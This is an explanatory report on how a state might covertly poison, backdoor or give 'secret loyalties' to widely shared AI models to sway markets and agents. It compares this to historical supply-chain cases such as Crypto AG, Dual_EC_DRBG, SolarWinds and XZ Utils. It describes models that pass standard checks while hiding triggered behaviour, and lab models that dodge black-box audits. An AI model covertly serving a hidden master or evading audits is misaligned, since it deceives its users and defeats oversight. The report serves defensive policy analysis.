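# Covert state manipulation of shared AI models to influence markets and AI agents

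## What this kind of manipulation would require

Covert manipulation of a shared AI model means secretly changing what the model tends to say or do, so that the people, firms and programs relying on it are influenced in the same direction without knowing why. A shared model is one that many separate users rely on, directly or through another product. A state that manipulated a widely used model might be able to influence prices, purchases or the behavior of AI agents, which are systems that trade, buy or write code on someone's behalf. Nobody has publicly documented a state doing this from start to finish, but parts of it have happened, and researchers have built other parts in the laboratory.

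### How a model is made, and who can reach it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a general-purpose model into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the open internet. In pre-training, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and it learns general patterns of language and fact. In post-training, they turn this raw model into an assistant or an agent by training it further on chosen examples, then rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't. Next they build the model into a larger system, as ChatGPT adds a chat window, content filters and web access to GPT-5. They then release it, either as a service they run themselves or as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In the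 sixth stage, they update it for as long as the product exists.

Different companies often handle different stages. A shop's customer-service bot may run on a model from a vendor the shop's customers have never heard of. Vendors also keep updating their models, so the one a firm tested in March may not be the one it relies on in June.

Outsiders can influence a model without breaking into any system, because developers gather so much of their training data from public sources. Data poisoning means placing material in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with frontier models, describes data poisoning by outsiders as "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot control whether the developer's filters catch the material, whether a training run uses it, or whether it has the intended effect. Outsiders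 can also influence a model after release through retrieval, when the model fetches web pages or documents as it answers.

Insiders are better placed to tamper with a model. Most post-training data is private, so altering it usually takes an insider or an intruder who has taken over an employee's access. Either can see how the filters work. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably vet this data less strictly than web data, since they expect tampering from the internet but may not expect it from their own staff.

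The vendor itself can change the data, the training, the standing instructions or the next update. Banerjee and Aarne single out senior executives, who can often override security controls and give a plausible business reason for unusual access. A state that has a hold over the vendor, whether through law, ownership, money or pressure, gains the same abilities. Customers of a hosted model see only its answers. Users of an open-weight model can keep a fixed copy, which protects them from later changes but not from those the vendor made before release, and nobody can recall the copies already in circulation.

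### The chain of conditions

For a state to get an economic result out of any of this, five things have to hold together:

1. The state has influence over the model, its data or its vendor.
2. The change survives the rest of training and the tests that follow.
3. Many users act on the altered output, in the same direction.
4. Their combined action has an economic effect that the state wants.
5. The vendor, the users and the regulators do not find out, at least until the effect has occurred.

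Public evidence is strongest for the first link, though still patchy. Investigators at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found material from the Pravda network, a set of pro-Kremlin websites, in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages (DFRLab, *Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). They judge that the network is "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of certain language models, but these findings don't show that it controls a model. Banerjee and Aarne report a case that got further. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator seeded public material that was used to train DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and users could then bypass its safeguards. This is their only example "in the wild", and it involved one person who had no state backing and was not trying to influence a market.

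*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes attacks on the successive stages of a language model as "largely theoretical in deployed LLMs" in its chapter on training. Its summary calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but Hershkovitz also counts attacks on other kinds of machine learning. The training chapter's assessment is therefore the more relevant one for shared language models.

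Direct attacks on the models look rarer still. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from Google Threat Intelligence Group, reports that Google's analysts saw none in 2025 by the state-linked hacking groups and influence operations they track. A later update from the group called frontier models "highly resilient to direct compromise" and reported that attackers were targeting the software around them. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed several such compromises, including one of LiteLLM, a tool that connects applications to several vendors' models. The group stole credentials and made money from them through ransomware and extortion gangs. So an attacker reached a component that many AI users share, and used it for ordinary theft. Google's evidence has some weight because few organisations see as much hostile activity, but Google sells frontier models, and its analysts can report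 only what they noticed.

The evidence for the second link comes from laboratories, where researchers have planted hidden behaviour in models that outlasts later safety training. These researchers usually control the training themselves, which an outsider does not. Hershkovitz explains that a carefully poisoned model still performs normally on clean test data, so it can pass standard quality checks with the hidden behaviour intact.

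On the third link, there is plenty of evidence that people use AI models, but much less about how they respond to the output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts almost a billion users of general-purpose AI by early 2026. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, and company statements that AI writes 25–30% of new code at major technology firms. These figures give little indication of how many users depend on the same model, and even less of what they do with its answers. Two banks that use the same vendor's model may give it different instructions and documents, and one of them may have an analyst check all the output.

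Still, sharing a model matters because it can give all its users the same bias. The unrelated mistakes of ten thousand buyers mostly cancel out in the total, but if they all use a model that tilts their choices one per cent towards the same supplier, that tilt does not cancel. Agents strengthen the effect because they act with much less human oversight, which removes people who might have ignored an odd recommendation.

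There is no public case of the fourth link. Hershkovitz cites four incidents as real-world evidence: users' corruption of Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, manipulation of Wikipedia and of a large image dataset, the Pravda network, and a research study on models that set doses of the drug warfarin. None of these moved a price, nor did Banerjee and Aarne's example, and Google describes no case that did.

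Concealment, the fifth link, makes all of this harder to interpret. Hershkovitz points out that a poisoned financial model would not look like a hack, because its effects would resemble a change in economic conditions. A successful operation might therefore leave no trace in the public record, so the current lack of public evidence does not prove safety, but it is also no reason to assume that the missing links exist.

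Banerjee and Aarne open with a fictional scenario that comes closest in this literature to covering the whole process, from corrupting a model to gaining economically. In the scenario, set in 2028, Chinese intelligence corrupts the training of a popular American coding agent. Banks, contractors and government agencies install its subtly flawed code, China uses the flaws to enter critical systems, and the developer discovers the problem nine months later. Government and industry then have to rewrite years' worth of software, and Chinese technology companies gain market share. The scenario includes every step, but the economic gain is a by-product of sabotage, and much of it comes after the manipulation is discovered.

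The five links depend on one another, so multiplying their separate odds would be a mistake. A state that controls the vendor secures the first link and much of the second, because the vendor also runs the tests. Other links conflict, because a stronger tilt makes both an economic effect and discovery more likely. The attacker therefore has to find a change large enough to matter in aggregate but small enough that no single user notices.

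### Sabotage, bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne sort attacks on a model by what the altered model does. Sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Developers should notice this, because they measure performance constantly. Subversion leaves the model working but makes it serve the attacker's interests, in one of three ways.

The simplest form is systematic bias, such as a consistent lean towards the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Banerjee and Aarne regard this as the least worrying form, because the lean is always present and an evaluator can find it by asking about sensitive topics repeatedly. Removing it is harder, they concede, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Their reasoning works well for politics, where the sensitive topics are well known, but is less convincing for commerce. A model might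 lean slightly towards one firm, one commodity or one country's suppliers, and an evaluator would have to guess which to ask about. There is also no agreed figure for how often an unbiased model should recommend a given supplier.

A basic backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular signal or situation occurs, so tests that never present those conditions will not reveal it. Banerjee and Aarne consider such backdoors technically feasible already. Backdoors are attractive for economic purposes mainly because, as Hershkovitz notes, a change can lie dormant until a crisis.

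Secret loyalties are the most serious category. Banerjee and Aarne use the term for a model that schemes for a hidden master across a wide range of situations, without needing a trigger, and adapts to avoid discovery. They say the attack may use the same method as a backdoor, and that the difference lies in how capable the model is. In mid-2026 they judged that existing models lacked the necessary awareness and agency but might acquire them soon, so this assessment may date quickly.

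*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) instead defines a model as secretly loyal if it covertly advances the interests of a specific person, organisation or state while appearing to operate normally. Unlike a standard backdoor, which ties a fixed trigger to a fixed action, a secret loyalty can take effect under varied conditions and lead to actions that nobody specified in advance. The researchers built the first laboratory examples of a narrow secret loyalty, which falls between a standard backdoor and the full version. A model can meet this definition without being a master schemer, so secretly loyal models may be closer to practical use than Banerjee and Aarne suggest.

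### Censorship, ordinary bias and accident

These categories aren't enough to determine whether a particular skewed model is the product of an attack. Suppose a purchasing assistant recommends one country's suppliers more often than an impartial expert would. Its training text may contain more about those suppliers, or the vendor may have introduced the preference by mistake in an update. The country's law may require the preference, and the vendor may say so openly. Someone may also have introduced it deliberately and in secret.

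The recommendations could be identical in all four cases. Only the last is covert manipulation, and it differs from the others in intent and secrecy, which a test of the model's answers can't detect. Open censorship can do damage, but a customer who knows about the rule can allow for it or choose another vendor. Ordinary bias and accidents can push many users in one direction just as covert manipulation would, so they are useful evidence about the third link, but not about whether a state is involved.

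Banerjee and Aarne define the integrity of an AI system as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", so a secret modification violates integrity even if it is authorised. When a vendor quietly alters its own model at a government's request, its managers have authorised the change, but it remains secret from everyone who relies on the product. Other cases are only partly secret. Anyone can read the Pravda network's pages, but investigators think the network writes them for AI models without saying so.

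### Why a state, and for what purpose

Banerjee and Aarne consider states, insiders, terrorist organisations and AI agents with goals of their own as possible attackers, and rank states as the most likely. States have strategic reasons to want influence over a rival's AI systems, can pay for long operations against well-defended targets, and have a record of similar attacks on nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. The main restraint is the risk of exposure, which would damage diplomatic relations and could provoke retaliation. Even rich states have limited resources, and may prefer to save their best intrusion tools for other targets.

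Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals off the list. In a footnote, they doubt that it would be worthwhile for someone to buy assets, bias the models that financial firms consult in favour of those assets, and profit when prices move. Nobody can predict how far a model's opinion will influence actual trades, and regulators watch for unusual positions. The attacker would also have to time the purchases around a change whose effects may take a long time to spread. The scheme demands a great deal of technical work, and simpler financial crimes are available.

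Hershkovitz is less dismissive. He lists criminal organisations among the likely poisoners and suggests they could corrupt fraud detectors or cause trading algorithms to misprice risk. But none of his four case studies involves a criminal group profiting in this way, and he does not answer the objections about timing and surveillance. Banerjee and Aarne's argument about profit is stronger, and it applies as much to a government that only wants money as to a criminal group.

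This objection applies much less to a government that wants to cause harm. Hershkovitz distinguishes profit from what he calls economic statecraft: destabilising financial institutions, weakening investors' confidence, or creating a cash shortage at a politically sensitive moment. A state with that aim need not forecast exact prices. It also need not hold a market position, and without one there are no suspicious trades for surveillance to detect. Timing still matters, but it depends on political events, and a change that takes effect a week late may be good enough. The cost objection still applies in another form, because a state that wants disruption can use conventional cyberattacks, whose results are easier to predict.

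Covert manipulation is poorly suited to coercion. To extract a concession, a government has to let its target know that the pressure will stop if the target gives way, which means admitting to at least some of the operation. A government can stay anonymous if it aims only to cause disruption, or to steer purchases towards its own companies over years. A small hidden bias is probably best suited to steering purchases, which requires no trading position, particular date or message to the victim. However, the change must last through repeated updates, and a cooperative vendor can arrange that far more easily than a hacker can.

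## Vendors steered in secret: Crypto AG and Dual_EC_DRBG

Two cases from cryptography show how long a state can secretly influence a vendor. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, promoted a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG whose output it could probably predict. The account of Dual_EC_DRBG rests partly on inference, unlike the Crypto AG case, which is thoroughly documented.

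### The owners of Crypto AG

Most of the inside story comes from two secret histories, one that CIA historians finished in 2004 and one that German intelligence officials compiled in 2008. Miller (2020), working with the German broadcaster ZDF, reported on both in the *Washington Post* article *The intelligence coup of the century*.

Crypto's founder, Boris Hagelin, had made his fortune selling simple cipher machines to the US Army in the Second World War. In 1951, over dinner in Washington, he agreed to sell his best models only to countries the United States approved of, and older, weaker ones to everyone else. The CIA later paid him a yearly retainer and gave the company marketing money so that governments would buy from Crypto rather than a rival. Nobody was tampering with the machines yet. In the 1960s, Hagelin needed outside help to keep up with the move to electronics, and the NSA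 supplied it. In 1967 Crypto released an electronic model whose inner workings came entirely from the NSA.

In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought Crypto AG for about $5.75 million and split the cost equally. A Liechtenstein law firm hid their ownership behind shell companies and bearer shares, which don't require owners to register their names. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement. When engineers wondered where the algorithms came from, executives let them believe that Siemens had provided them. This was plausible because Siemens did advise the company, in return for 5% of its sales.

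Crypto made secure machines for friendly governments and rigged ones for the rest of the world. A rigged machine's output looked random but repeated itself often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern, which sometimes cut months of codebreaking to seconds. The documents list at least 62 customers. Saudi Arabia was the largest in 1981, followed by Iran, Italy, Indonesia and Iraq. The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto because they suspected it had ties to the West.

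The owners gained a great deal of intelligence. At times, Crypto machines accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. According to the CIA history, 80 to 90% of Iran's communications were readable, and the United States intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages during Iran's war with Iraq. The United States also passed intelligence about Argentina to Britain during the Falklands War. The company made money too, and the BND handed over the CIA's share of the profits in cash in an underground garage. Miller notes that the histories reflect the biases of the people who ran the operation, so their claims of success deserve more caution than their account of the company's ownership.

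### Suspicious engineers and loyal customers

Crypto's managers repeatedly stopped its engineers from fixing the flaws they found. In 1977, after the NSA complained that it could suddenly no longer read Syria's diplomatic traffic, the chief executive fired Peter Frutiger, an engineer who had apparently repaired Syria's machines without permission. A year later the company hired Mengia Caflisch, whom NSA officials considered "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague examined one machine and became convinced that they could break its code by comparing just 100 characters of coded text with the original. Caflisch later designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it would be unable to break it. Executives noticed only after the algorithm had gone into 50 machines, which they sold to banks to keep them away from foreign governments.

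The chief executive once told a few of the researchers that Crypto "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They took this to mean that the German government had imposed limits, and it seems to have quietened them. The agencies then recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, as the company's scientific adviser. He met American and German codebreakers in secret every six weeks and brought their designs back to engineers who lacked the standing to challenge him. According to the German history, rigged algorithms now had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and easy to pass off as human error.

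Customers also became suspicious. After the Falklands War, Argentina decided that its machines were compromised, so Widman flew to Buenos Aires, blamed an outdated speech scrambler, and persuaded the Argentines to keep buying. Libya also used Crypto machines, so Iran became worried in 1986 when President Reagan publicly described messages that the United States could only have got by reading Libya's coded traffic. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Buehler, who knew nothing about the operation, and held him for nine months. Buehler took his doubts to the Swiss media, and at least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts. Iran was not one of them, and according to the CIA history it resumed buying almost immediately.

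The publicity frightened the BND, which sold its share to the CIA in 1993 for $17 million. Current and former officials told Miller that the CIA carried on until 2018, partly because many governments never got around to replacing their machines.

### The Swiss inquiry

Two days after Miller's article appeared, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel) opened an inquiry. It heard 32 current and former officials and obtained files from a wartime installation where the Swiss foreign intelligence service had kept a private archive. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) confirms that American and German intelligence owned the company and that it exported weak machines. The committee had no doubt that the CIA history was authentic, although it found the passages about Switzerland often imprecise and sometimes wrong. The Swiss files make the case much stronger because it no longer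 depends on the CIA's account of itself.

They also show how close the authorities had come to the truth. In 1977 Crypto's former head of research told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and that it built weaknesses into its exports. The police found no proof. They investigated again in 1994, after the Buehler affair, and questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two of them could describe any tampering, and the police could trace the company's ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation backed by West German money.

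By then the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 who owned Crypto, but it told the police it had no sign that foreign services were behind the company. It also kept the secret from successive defence ministers, and within the service only the head and one or two others knew.

### How Dual_EC_DRBG could be predicted

Dual_EC_DRBG, usually shortened to Dual EC, is a random number generator that the NSA designed and that NIST, the US standards agency, published as part of a standard in 2006. It keeps a secret number, called its state, and uses it to produce a stream of numbers that look random. Programs make encryption keys from that stream, so anyone who can predict it can often read what the keys protect.

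The design relies on two published constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a number is easy, but there is no publicly known practical way to recover the number from the result. At each step the generator multiplies its state, s, by Q and releases most of the result as output. It also multiplies s by P to get its next state. The two results look unrelated to an outsider.

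If whoever chose the constants knows a number d for which P = d × Q, they can multiply the output, s × Q, by d. This gives s × d × Q, which equals s × P, the generator's next state, and from that they can calculate everything the generator will produce. In practice the generator uses only one coordinate of each point and withholds two of that coordinate's 32 bytes, so the attacker has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which is little work for a computer.

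Some such d always exists, and the danger is that somebody may know it. The constants don't show whether anybody does. Anyone who picks d first can easily calculate a matching pair of points, but there is no practical way to find d from the pair alone. Cryptographers call this a backdoor too, although here the word means a secret way in for whoever holds d, and no special signal changes how the generator behaves.

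Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, presented this attack at a conference in August 2007. They showed that a backdoor was possible, but not that anyone had one. Dual EC stayed in the standard for years afterwards.

### What the record shows about the NSA's intent

In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz, Garman and colleagues, 2018) describes the article as "strongly implying" that the NSA had engineered Dual EC to be vulnerable to attack. The article didn't name Dual EC, but it referred to a 2006 standard in which two Microsoft cryptographers had found a fatal weakness in 2007, a description that fits only Dual EC.

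NIST then advised people to stop using the generator. It acknowledged that nobody had described the "provenance" of the constants, according to *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016). NIST removed Dual EC from the standard in 2014. A year later, the NSA's director of research called the agency's failure to drop its support after 2007 "regrettable", according to *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020). The remark is an admission of poor judgement and doesn't establish whether the NSA held d.

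RSA, a large American security company, had also made Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE, its toolkit for software developers. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual EC the default. RSA denied ever entering a contract intending to weaken its products. If the report is right, the NSA paid to spread its own design, but the payment doesn't show that RSA knew of a backdoor.

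Researchers differ on how much this evidence proves. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) treats a deliberate NSA backdoor as confirmed, while *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017) calls it "alleged". The NSA's role in the design, the unexplained constants and the agency's continued support are all on record. Nobody has published d or shown the NSA using it, so the claim that the agency built a backdoor on purpose is still an inference, though a strong one. Project Bullrun, a website where cryptographers publish research on Dual EC, reports that the standard's 2007 revision removed one obstacle to exploiting the algorithm, and that the NSA co-wrote a proposed addition to a common internet security protocol that would have removed another. Each change might have an innocent explanation, but innocent explanations for all of them are less plausible.

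The backdoored generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, was the default in BSAFE, but *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* reports that it seems to have seen little use in practice. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) exaggerates its reach by describing it as the default for all encryption from 2006 to 2013.

### The intruders at Juniper

In 2008 Juniper Networks added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices, which protect connections between offices and remote workers. Juniper replaced the standard's Q with its own, and said later that it passed Dual EC's output through a second generator, which should have blocked the attack. Checkoway and colleagues reconstructed the code from dozens of released versions and found that a programming error stopped the second generator from ever running. Raw Dual EC output went out on the network, and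 anyone who knew the d for Juniper's Q could have decrypted customers' traffic. Juniper has never explained how it chose that Q.

In 2012 somebody got into Juniper's source code and swapped in a different Q, presumably one whose d they knew. They also changed the expected answer in the software's self-test so that the test would still pass. Juniper shipped the intruders' Q in its official releases for about three years, until it found the unauthorised code in December 2015. To check that the attack worked, the researchers bought a device, installed their own Q and decrypted its connections. Juniper declined to say more about the intrusion, and there is no public evidence of which messages the intruders read, if any.

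### What carries over to AI vendors

The agencies owned Crypto for 48 years, and only a handful of people inside the company knew. This suggests that a large workforce may not expose a secretly steered AI vendor. Crypto's engineers did notice problems, but a partial explanation and a respected superior were enough to keep most of them quiet. An AI company could probably offer more convincing excuses, because its staff already expect unexplained changes to a model for legal, commercial or safety reasons.

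Suspicious customers would also struggle to prove anything by testing. After the 1977 accusation, a Swiss army signals office recommended obtaining a suspect machine from abroad, which took until 1982. A year later, the office reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, even though the circuits didn't match the user documentation. The laboratory that evaluated Juniper's ScreenOS for the US government failed to notice that the second generator never ran. No test of the output could have revealed the swapped constant, because the numbers looked as random as before. Customers who see only a hosted AI model's answers are in a similar position.

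GPDel found that Crypto had never sold weak machines to the Swiss government, and gave much of the credit to Swiss experts who could inspect the equipment and influence its design. Another Swiss supplier did sell the government insecure devices. Few buyers of AI models have the access those experts had. Even an open-weight model lacks a readable design like Dual EC's, in which two outsiders found the problem by doing the mathematics.

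Others also made use of both weaknesses. The Swiss foreign intelligence service collected technical details of Crypto's weak ciphers to break them too, at first covertly and later with American consent. The intruders at Juniper only had to change a constant, because the company had already built everything else they needed. A government that planted a hidden preference in an AI model would run the same risk, since a rival who discovered it might exploit or redirect it.

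The comparison is limited because both cases served espionage and neither aimed to move an economy. A spy agency benefits from each customer separately, so Iran's messages were valuable regardless of what other countries bought, while an economic operation needs many users to act in the same direction. Reading a message also leaves it unchanged, so the victim has nothing to notice, whereas a shift in purchases or prices is visible in principle. The NSA could tell immediately whether its weakness still worked, as it did when it could no longer read Syria's traffic, but a state that biased a model's recommendations would have to separate its own effect from everything else that moves sales and prices.

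## Trusted software turned against its users: NotPetya, SolarWinds, XZ Utils and Binance

A state that cannot buy or pressure a vendor may still be able to break into one. In a supply-chain compromise, intruders alter a product before it leaves the vendor, and customers install it themselves because they trust the supplier. NotPetya, SolarWinds and XZ Utils are well-documented examples, though none of them involved an AI model. The Binance theft of October 2026 involved an AI tool, but the thieves were targeting a single company.

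### NotPetya

In 2017 most Ukrainian businesses filed their taxes with M.E.Doc, an accounting program from a small family firm in Kyiv. Intruders got into the firm's update system that spring. ESET, a Slovak security company, later found hidden code in at least three of the updates released between April and June. The code gave the intruders access to customers' computers and collected each business's official registration number, so they could tell which business each computer belonged to.

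The attackers could have used those numbers to pick targets. Instead, on 27 June, the day before a Ukrainian national holiday, they used M.E.Doc to launch a program that spread between computers by itself and scrambled the data on each one. A message on the screen demanded a ransom. Researchers first took the program for Petya, a known piece of criminal ransomware. They called it NotPetya once they realised that it was something else and that the attackers could not restore the data even if a victim paid.

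The NotPetya attack was obvious within minutes. Investigators suspected M.E.Doc the same day, but by then the hidden code had gone unnoticed in its updates for about ten weeks.

Andy Greenberg's *Wired* article *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) gives the fullest account of the damage. In Ukraine, NotPetya hit hospitals, power companies, airports and more than 22 banks, and a senior official estimated that it wiped a tenth of the country's computers. It then spread from the Ukrainian offices of multinational companies through their networks. It got into Maersk, the Danish company that handled nearly a fifth of the world's container shipping, through one computer in Odesa on which a finance executive had asked for M.E.Doc to be installed. Maersk's chairman later said that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Merck, an American drugmaker, lost so much production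 that it borrowed vaccine doses from a US government stockpile. The American and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence, but Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, also reported an attack, which suggests that the attackers could not control where the program spread.

The usual estimate of the total damage is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, then President Trump's homeland security adviser, confirmed to Greenberg after leaving office. The White House never published the calculation. Greenberg lists losses for six large companies: $870 million at Merck, $400 million at FedEx, $384 million at the French building-materials firm Saint-Gobain, $300 million at Maersk, $188 million at the food company Mondelez and $129 million at Reckitt Benckiser, which makes household goods. These add up to about $2.3 billion, so more than three quarters of the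 White House figure must cover other victims and indirect costs. The company figures are also uncertain. Merck later put its loss at about $1.4 billion in a dispute with its insurers.

*Pirates without Borders*, a study by Matteo Crosignani, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva first published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2020, gives some independent support for a total of that size. It compared customers of NotPetya's direct victims with similar firms whose suppliers had escaped, and estimated that the customers lost $7.3 billion in profits, about four times what the direct victims had reported losing. Customers with few alternative suppliers did worst. The study and the White House measured different things, so their totals may be close only by coincidence. The study does show that most of the damage may fall on firms that never installed the compromised product.

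### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps large organisations monitor their computer networks. Orion needs extensive access to those networks, which makes it attractive to intruders. Intruders broke into SolarWinds' own network in 2019 and first made a harmless change to Orion, apparently to check that it would reach customers unnoticed. Between March and June 2020, SolarWinds sent out updates that contained a backdoor. The updates carried the company's genuine digital signature because the intruders had inserted their code before SolarWinds signed them.

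SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers installed an altered update. The intruders used it to go further into the systems of only a small fraction of them. In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, who led the White House response, put that group at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The agencies included the Treasury, Commerce and Justice departments, where the intruders read some email. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service and described the operation as intelligence gathering.

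Every Orion customer got the same update, so the intruders could not easily reach the Treasury without also reaching thousands of organisations they had no interest in. The hidden code waited for up to two weeks, then sent back enough information to identify the organisation it was in. The intruders could then choose where to continue, which is why they went further in only roughly 100 of the 18,000 organisations that received the code.

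The SolarWinds intruders had good reasons to leave most of their victims alone. Breaking further into a network takes skilled people, and each new step leaves traces that somebody may find. All the victims had the same hidden code, so its discovery at a minor company would have ended the intruders' access to every other target, including the Treasury. The intruders even removed their code from SolarWinds' own systems in June 2020, six months before anyone found the operation.

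FireEye, an American security company and one of the intruders' chosen targets, caught them in late 2020 after noticing that somebody had registered a new phone to approve log-ins for an employee's account. The employee said the phone wasn't theirs. FireEye found that the intruders had stolen the tools it used to test clients' defences, and traced the break-in to Orion. It went public in December, almost nine months after the altered updates began circulating.

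The financial damage is hard to total, but nothing suggests it came near NotPetya's. BitSight and Kovrr, two firms that measure cyber risk, made an early estimate of $90 million in insured losses. SolarWinds' shares lost about 40% of their value in a week, and the company later paid $26 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit. Victims also spent a great deal of staff time working out what the intruders had read and whether they were still inside, and no public total includes that time. The intruders destroyed nothing, and their victims were able to continue ordinary business.

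### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free data compression program that comes with almost every version of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. For years Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, maintained it more or less alone as an unpaid hobby. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. In 2022, previously unknown accounts that later vanished complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over some control, even after he had told them that his health limited what he could do. Jia Tan gradually took on more of the work and by 2023 was publishing official releases.

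In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a backdoor, partly hidden in files that looked like test data. On some Linux systems the backdoor interfered with the program that administrators use to log in remotely, and it would have let anyone with a particular secret key take control of the machine. A rival who found the backdoor couldn't use it without this key, which served the same purpose as the number *d* in Dual_EC_DRBG.

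Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who also works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by accident in March 2024. He was measuring the speed of database software on a test machine when he noticed that remote log-ins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than they should have. He remembered an odd error message from a few weeks earlier, traced both problems to XZ Utils, and published his findings on 29 March. Linux suppliers withdrew the release within hours.

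The backdoored version of XZ Utils had been out for five weeks. It had reached test and fast-moving versions of several Linux systems, including Fedora and Debian, but not the stable versions that most companies run. Nobody is known to have used the backdoor, and the harm was mainly the labour of checking and replacing software. If Freund had missed the delay, the backdoor would probably have gone into the next stable releases and from there to a very large number of servers. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Many researchers suspected a state because Jia Tan had worked patiently for two years with no obvious income, but patience alone is weak evidence of state backing.

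Freund became suspicious because a flaw in the XZ Utils backdoor slowed the software down. He could then read the code, so his discovery is often described as a success for open software, but everyone else who could have read the code had missed the backdoor. A tampered AI model might give no such sign. Changing a model's trained parameters doesn't add any calculation, so the altered model can run at the same speed as the original.

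### Binance

Most of what is known about the much more recent theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, comes from Binance itself. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarises the report that the company published on 3 November, five days after the theft.

The campaign began in June 2026, when an engineer tried to install a popular AI coding tool and downloaded malicious software instead. According to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), the hackers had advertised their version so that it appeared above the real one in search results. Binance detected the malicious software and replaced the engineer's computer, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the team that develops its wallets, the systems that hold and move customers' cryptocurrency.

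In September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed with a company that didn't exist and met its supposed chief executive by video. The interviewers set a programming exercise whose files contained malicious code. Binance's security software missed the code, and the hackers erased traces of their entry. EconoTimes' *SEAL Dates Binance Intrusion to September, About Eight Weeks Before Breach* (2026) reports that Security Alliance, a group of security researchers, also dates the intruders' access to September, about eight weeks before the theft.

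On 20 October the hackers used that engineer's computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to take over the computers of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they moved 233 million of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets in four minutes. They apparently did not need to copy the secret keys that control the wallets, because they could get Binance's signing service to approve transfers. The first transfers came to almost $400 million and set off an internal alert, but another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left while staff were investigating. Greig reports that Binance had no procedure for revoking the permissions and had to devise one during the attack. The last transfer went through nearly four hours after the first.

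Binance put the total at $6.34 billion. That figure may change as the company finishes its accounts and token prices move, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Says Oct. 29 Breach Affected $6.34 Billion in Digital Assets* (2026). Other firms helped freeze or intercept about $2.85 billion, leaving roughly $3.5 billion out of reach. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reports that the FBI blamed North Korea. North Korea denied the accusation.

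Customers seem to have escaped most of the direct loss. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published within hours of the theft, promised to use the company's emergency fund and its own money to cover all losses. EconoTimes reports that Binance had replaced 98% of the missing assets by 31 October. Customers still withdrew a net $4.72 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026). *Binance flags 'potential security issue,' says approximately $6.3 billion impacted* (Huamani, 2026) reports that bitcoin fell 3.2% on the evening of the attack. The timing suggests that the theft contributed, but bitcoin often moves that much in a day for other reasons.

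### A hijacked tool and a poisoned model

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the attackers' methods were mostly old: a fake recruiter, a malicious file, stolen passwords, tampered developer software and an unnecessarily broad permission. "None of it required a model," he said. He considered the attack new because the hackers turned one of Binance's own AI tools against it. Segal thinks security specialists, who have spent years asking what attackers could do with AI, have paid too little attention to the AI systems that companies install themselves. He called the hack the first large incident on the public record to show that danger.

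Segal's list fits Binance's account and is a useful corrective to headlines about AI-powered theft, but the AI tool's importance is harder to judge. Binance included "compromised internal AI tooling" among the hackers' techniques, which could mean that they altered the tool or only gave it instructions from an engineer's account. Neither Greig nor The Straits Times explains which they did or what the tool could do. The hackers already controlled one engineer's computer and may have had other ways to reach the next two.

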